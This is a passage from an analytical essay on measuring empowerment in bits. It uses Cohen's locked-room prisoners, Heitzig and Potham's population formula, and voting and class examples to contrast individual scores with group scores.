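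Adding up people's scores has another problem besides the weights. In Cohen's locked room, the door shuts for good behind the first person to leave. Each of the ten prisoners still has 1 bit of empowerment if the other nine stay, the same as in a room whose door stays open, so the scores add up to 10 bits in both rooms. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a population doesn't simply add scores, but with ξ = 1 it also gives both rooms the same value, −log₂(10 × ½), or about −2.32 bits. Their axiom "Individualism" guarantees that the two values are equal, because the individual scores are identical.

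One way to measure the difference is to treat the group as a single agent that decides what all ten prisoners do. In the open room, any combination of prisoners can leave, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. In the locked room, either nobody leaves or exactly one prisoner does, which makes 11 outcomes, or log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits.

| Prisoners acting together while the rest stay | Locked room | Open room |
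|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 2.58 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 | 3.46 bits | 10 bits |

The rooms differ even with only two people. In the open room, the group's score equals the sum of its members' scores, because nobody's exit affects anybody else's. In the locked room, the group's score is less than that sum, and the gap grows with the size of the group.

An individualist can accept this calculation, since it involves only people, what they can do and a door, but may object that it overstates the group's power. Ten strangers can't choose among the eleven outcomes unless they have some way of deciding who leaves, and if they race for the door, none of them controls which outcome occurs. A structuralist can answer that the score measures the limit set by the room, since the ten can't exceed 3.46 bits however well they cooperate. If an earthquake blocked the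 open door and left only the tunnel that collapses behind the first person through it, the group would lose about 6.5 bits though no agent had acted. Each prisoner's own score, calculated on the assumption that the others stay, would remain at 1 bit.

The modeller can also keep individual scores without predicting what other people will do, as the Banzhaf index does for voters. If all combinations of the prisoners' wishes are equally likely, each prisoner in the locked room scores 0.06 bits on Heitzig and Potham's individual measure, compared with 1 bit in the open room. The score depends on the prisoner's position, so anyone in that position would have the same score.

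Suppose the other nine prisoners have sincerely promised never to leave. An individualist will say that the tenth can now walk out whenever she likes, so a score of 0.06 bits is too low. A structuralist will say that she can leave only as long as the others keep their word, and that the low score correctly reflects her dependence on them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is about what she can do today and the second is about what her position guarantees.

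Scoring positions by the rules can also miss inequality. In Ingham and Kolodny's example of a permanent white majority, it gives every voter the same power. The inequality appears only when each group is scored as a whole, with the white voters at 1 bit and the black voters at zero.

Group scores can also hide an important limit. Suppose a thousand workers could all leave the working class, and then half of the ways out close, so that at most five hundred can leave. If the workers are treated as one agent, their empowerment falls only from 1,000 bits to about 999, because slightly more than half of all possible combinations of who leaves and who stays have at most five hundred people leaving. The score depends on how many different outcomes the group can reach, and the outcome in which everyone leaves has no more weight than any other. To find out how many workers are stuck, a researcher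 has to count the ways out.
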